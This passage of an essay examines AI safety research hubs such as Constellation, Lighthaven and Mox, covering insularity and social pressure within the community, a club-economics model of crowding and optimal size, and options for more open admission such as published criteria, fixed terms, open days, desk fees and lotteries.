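Close friendships can make it harder to remove someone. A manager can easily withdraw a stranger's guest pass, but may hesitate to suspend a senior researcher who is a friend, a former colleague and a draw for many people in the building. The hub could have someone from outside the community hear serious complaints, publish its rules of conduct and allow appeals, while keeping the power to suspend somebody immediately. These measures would take some money and management time, but none of them requires the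 hub to be invitation-only.

### The charge of insularity

People who trust each other may stop checking their ideas with outsiders. Ahmed and colleagues argued in a 2024 study of AI safety's culture that the community's ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student reads the forums, takes the careers advice and joins an organisation founded by people who did the same. She later judges research by standards she learned from the people whose work she is judging.

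There are respectable reasons for relying on familiar people. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for his own team, told Transformer that it was far easier to work with someone he knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time in AI. But the time saved benefits insiders, who see that benefit much more easily than the harm from missing a mistake or overlooking a potential colleague.

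David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues. One of the three reasons they tended to give was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." That may sometimes be true, but a researcher who spends every day in a building full of people who agree with her will have trouble finding out whether it is.

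Some insiders share the worry. Transformer's essay on "normies", meaning people outside the AI world, mentions a survey from about 2024 of 17 prominent AI safety experts on the community's big mistakes. Their main complaints were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. The sample is small, but the experts had little reason to exaggerate their own field's faults.

The most direct testimony that closeness harms thinking is still Habryka's 2022 note, published by Lightcone, about people in alignment who thought better after leaving Berkeley or getting some social distance from the core of its community. These people knew Berkeley well, which gives the note some weight, but there are reasons to be careful with it. People who leave a place tend to believe they were right to leave, and those who lost touch or gave up on AI safety after leaving were less likely to tell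 Habryka about it. Leaving a crowded social life may also make people feel cleverer for only a few months. And "social distance" need not mean avoiding an office, since someone could keep a desk and skip the parties.

In the same note, Habryka gave more specific evidence of pressure on what people could say. Several influential people had recently asked him to delete posts and comments on LessWrong, or to threaten their authors with action by the moderators. Topics included whether OpenAI took alignment seriously, the use of gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild population) against malaria, and research on raising human intelligence. He wrote that none of them had first left a comment arguing against what they wanted removed.

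LessWrong is open to the public, so opening a hub's doors wouldn't necessarily prevent this sort of thing. It seems to have mattered more that influential people could privately pressure the person in charge. A hub manager who depends on a few funders and senior researchers can be pressured in the same way, in a lunch conversation that leaves no record.

But people at the centre of the field often disagree in public. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided", and Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its own work on it. In 2022 Habryka complained that the community could hardly consider slowing down AI. By 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, was speaking at a protest against the AI race. So the community's views can change, though prominent people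 risk less by disagreeing than newcomers do.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, defends a more closed approach to politics. He thinks AI safety's main strengths are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could destroy both. There is also a historical argument for discretion. Transformer points out that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* spread worries about AI but also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. But these arguments are about public campaigns, and a hub could admit a sceptical linguist without starting one.

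Closed doors can also make outsiders trust the field less. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, said in the survey of experts that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust stated motives when the results look the same as seeking power. Suppose an evaluator approves an AI company's model, and its staff eat lunch with the company's staff every day. They may be honest, but outsiders have no way to check. The evaluator can reassure outsiders by publishing its methods and results and disclosing the connection.

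Dunn and colleagues wrote that they valued "thoughtful critics and varied perspectives" at their event, but their guest list was more likely to bring in critics of a particular method than critics of the whole approach. A hub that wanted critics of the whole approach could reserve a few desks for them, starting with the academics who complain that interpretability researchers reinvent old methods. The evidence from Paris suggests that such dissimilar neighbours may also gain the most from each other.

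Lighthaven tries to combine a small resident group with a more open venue. Habryka, who is judging his own project, considers it "a lot more curated, and a lot less insular" than the old offices, because it has few residents but hosts large events that bring in people from neighbouring communities. These aims are compatible, since a hub can choose carefully who gets a permanent desk and still let plenty of other people argue with the residents.

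### Focus and crowding

Constellation describes the aim of its events as "Getting the right people in the same room." If too many other people are there, the right people may not find each other. Members also need quiet and somewhere to hold meetings. Managers have limited attention too. Pace thought he had to spend at least 20% of his working week in an office, and ideally about half, to see how its culture was changing and what problems people had.

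A simple model shows why members and outsiders may disagree about the right size. Suppose that in a hub with n members, each gets a benefit of

n − 0.0025n²

points. The first part grows because every extra member is another possible collaborator. The second is the cost of crowding, which is small at first and then rises quickly. The total benefit is n times as large, or n² − 0.0025n³.

| Members | Benefit to each | Total benefit |
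|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 7,500 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 267 | 89 | 23,700 |
| 300 | 75 | 22,500 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 |

Each member benefits most when there are 200 members, but the total benefit is highest at about 267. If membership grows from 200 to 267, each original member loses about 11 points and each of the 67 newcomers gains about 89, for a total loss of about 2,240 and a total gain of about 5,950. If the original members control admissions and consider only their own benefit, they will stop at 200, even if they like all the applicants.

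The economist James Buchanan studied this kind of problem in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). Members of his clubs share something, such as a swimming pool, that many people can use at once until it gets crowded. They welcome newcomers as long as the saving from splitting the bill outweighs the extra crowding. Buchanan looked for the size that suits a typical member, which in this example is 200. Later economists pointed out that the size with the greatest total benefit can be larger, because members don't count what outsiders would gain by joining.

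Hubs differ from Buchanan's clubs in who pays. At Mox, another member's fee helps keep the building open, so existing members have some reason to want more of them. At a donor-funded hub, existing members save nothing when someone joins, and the lunch queue gets longer. In the example, each newcomer could make up for the crowding by giving up about 34 of her 89 points, perhaps as a fee that pays for more meeting rooms.

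But keeping a hub small isn't necessarily selfish. If 400 qualified people want places, two hubs of 200 would produce 40,000 points, while one hub that takes 267 and turns away the rest would produce 23,700. Ignoring the cost of a second building, two equal hubs produce more than one once there are more than about 267 people to house. So a full hub could help the people it turns away by helping them start another.

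In the model, everyone is equally good company. But if most of the senior researchers are in the first building, the second will be worth less to its members, even if the food is good. A new hub might need to attract a few well-known people before it could offer newcomers anything similar.

Nobody knows the real shape of the curve for any hub. The weekly attendance Constellation reported more than doubled between 2025 and its 2026 job advert, *Senior Business Operations Generalist*. Constellation was also planning to add five to eight people to the team that runs its building. Presumably it either didn't think it was already too big or thought the benefit to the field was worth some crowding.

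Senior researchers' time may run out well before desks do. If ten of them each give newcomers four hours a week, 100 newcomers get 24 minutes each a week and 200 get 12. This is a reason to ration the researchers' time, for example with bookable office hours or a weekly group session, but not necessarily to limit access to the building, since many newcomers would be glad of a desk among other newcomers.

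### What a less exclusive hub would cost

Hubs could easily publish their admission criteria and the number of people they accept and reject. Collecting the figures might take a few days a year, and a small hub could combine several years to avoid identifying anyone. Some applicants would tailor their applications to the criteria, and a low acceptance rate might discourage others. There's little evidence that publishing would change who gets in, but people could decide whether applying was worth their time, and funders could see whether hubs actually admit people through open applications.

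Fixed terms let more people use the same space. If a hub has 200 desks and members stay for an average of five years, 40 desks come free each year. Reserving 50 of the 200 desks for six-month stays would serve 100 people a year in those desks, roughly the scale of Constellation's visiting fellowship. Short terms suit individuals better than organisations, because a team of eight can't easily move twice a year, and neighbouring labs in Paris took at least two years to start working together.

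Open days would reach more people for less time each. *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings* lists a price of roughly $100 to $250 per person per day. At that price, a monthly open day for 50 people would cost $60,000 to $150,000 a year, and probably less for a hub that already has the space and a cook. The Harvard experiment suggests that even 90 minutes in a room can start a few collaborations, but those researchers were all looking for a grant. An open day would probably work better with a common task, such as reviewing each other's draft proposals.

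People who depend on a free desk have a reason to flatter whoever grants it, and charging for access weakens that reason. Someone Pace interviewed at the Lightcone Offices often couldn't tell whether newcomers were really interested in some research or were trying to work out how to get rewarded. Habryka found relations at Lighthaven less sycophantic once people paid. He now favours charging whenever possible, though he expects this to prevent some worthwhile arrangements.

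This is one founder's impression, and payment may not be the only cause, since Lighthaven also has far fewer residents than the old offices and hosts different activities. Charging also keeps out people who can't pay. Discounts help, but if the manager decides who deserves one, people again have some incentive to flatter the manager. Lighthaven sets prices case by case and charges less for projects its team thinks are good for the world.

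A funder could avoid this by giving researchers money for a desk and letting them choose the hub. The hubs would then have to compete for these researchers. At $595 a month, the top of Mox's range for a shared desk, a year's access for 50 people would cost $357,000. Somebody would still have to decide who gets the money, but that person needn't work in the building.

Lotteries remove the most personal judgement, and several science funders use them for part of their selection. The argument for them is that close decisions are unreliable. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) used panel scores for about 2,700 Australian medical proposals to calculate how often each would have been funded with slightly different panel members. About 9% would always have been funded, 61% never would, and the result for the other 29% depended on who was on the panel.

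Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery among the proposals that reviewers consider suitable. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% found the lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% didn't. Only 40% supported lotteries for other kinds of grant. Winners favoured the lottery more than losers did, and most respondents said it hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications.

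In 2022 the British Academy began drawing lots among the applications it judged good enough for its small research grants. It has since reported that the awards reach a wider range of universities and more researchers from ethnic minorities. That's encouraging for anyone who wants hubs to admit more strangers, but the comparison is between different years, and the lottery may have attracted different applicants. The scheme hasn't shown whether the projects chosen by lot turned out better or worse than those a committee would have picked.

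A hub could admit the few applicants whom all its reviewers want, reject those who clearly don't qualify, and draw lots among the rest. It would check identities and any serious complaints before the draw, so a lottery needn't weaken security. The hub would lose its reviewers' judgment of the people in the middle, but that may not be much of a loss, since application scores at MATS didn't predict mentors' later ratings very reliably. A lottery suits visiting fellowships better than permanent membership, because members are more likely to accept someone picked by lot if the stay lasts only a few months.
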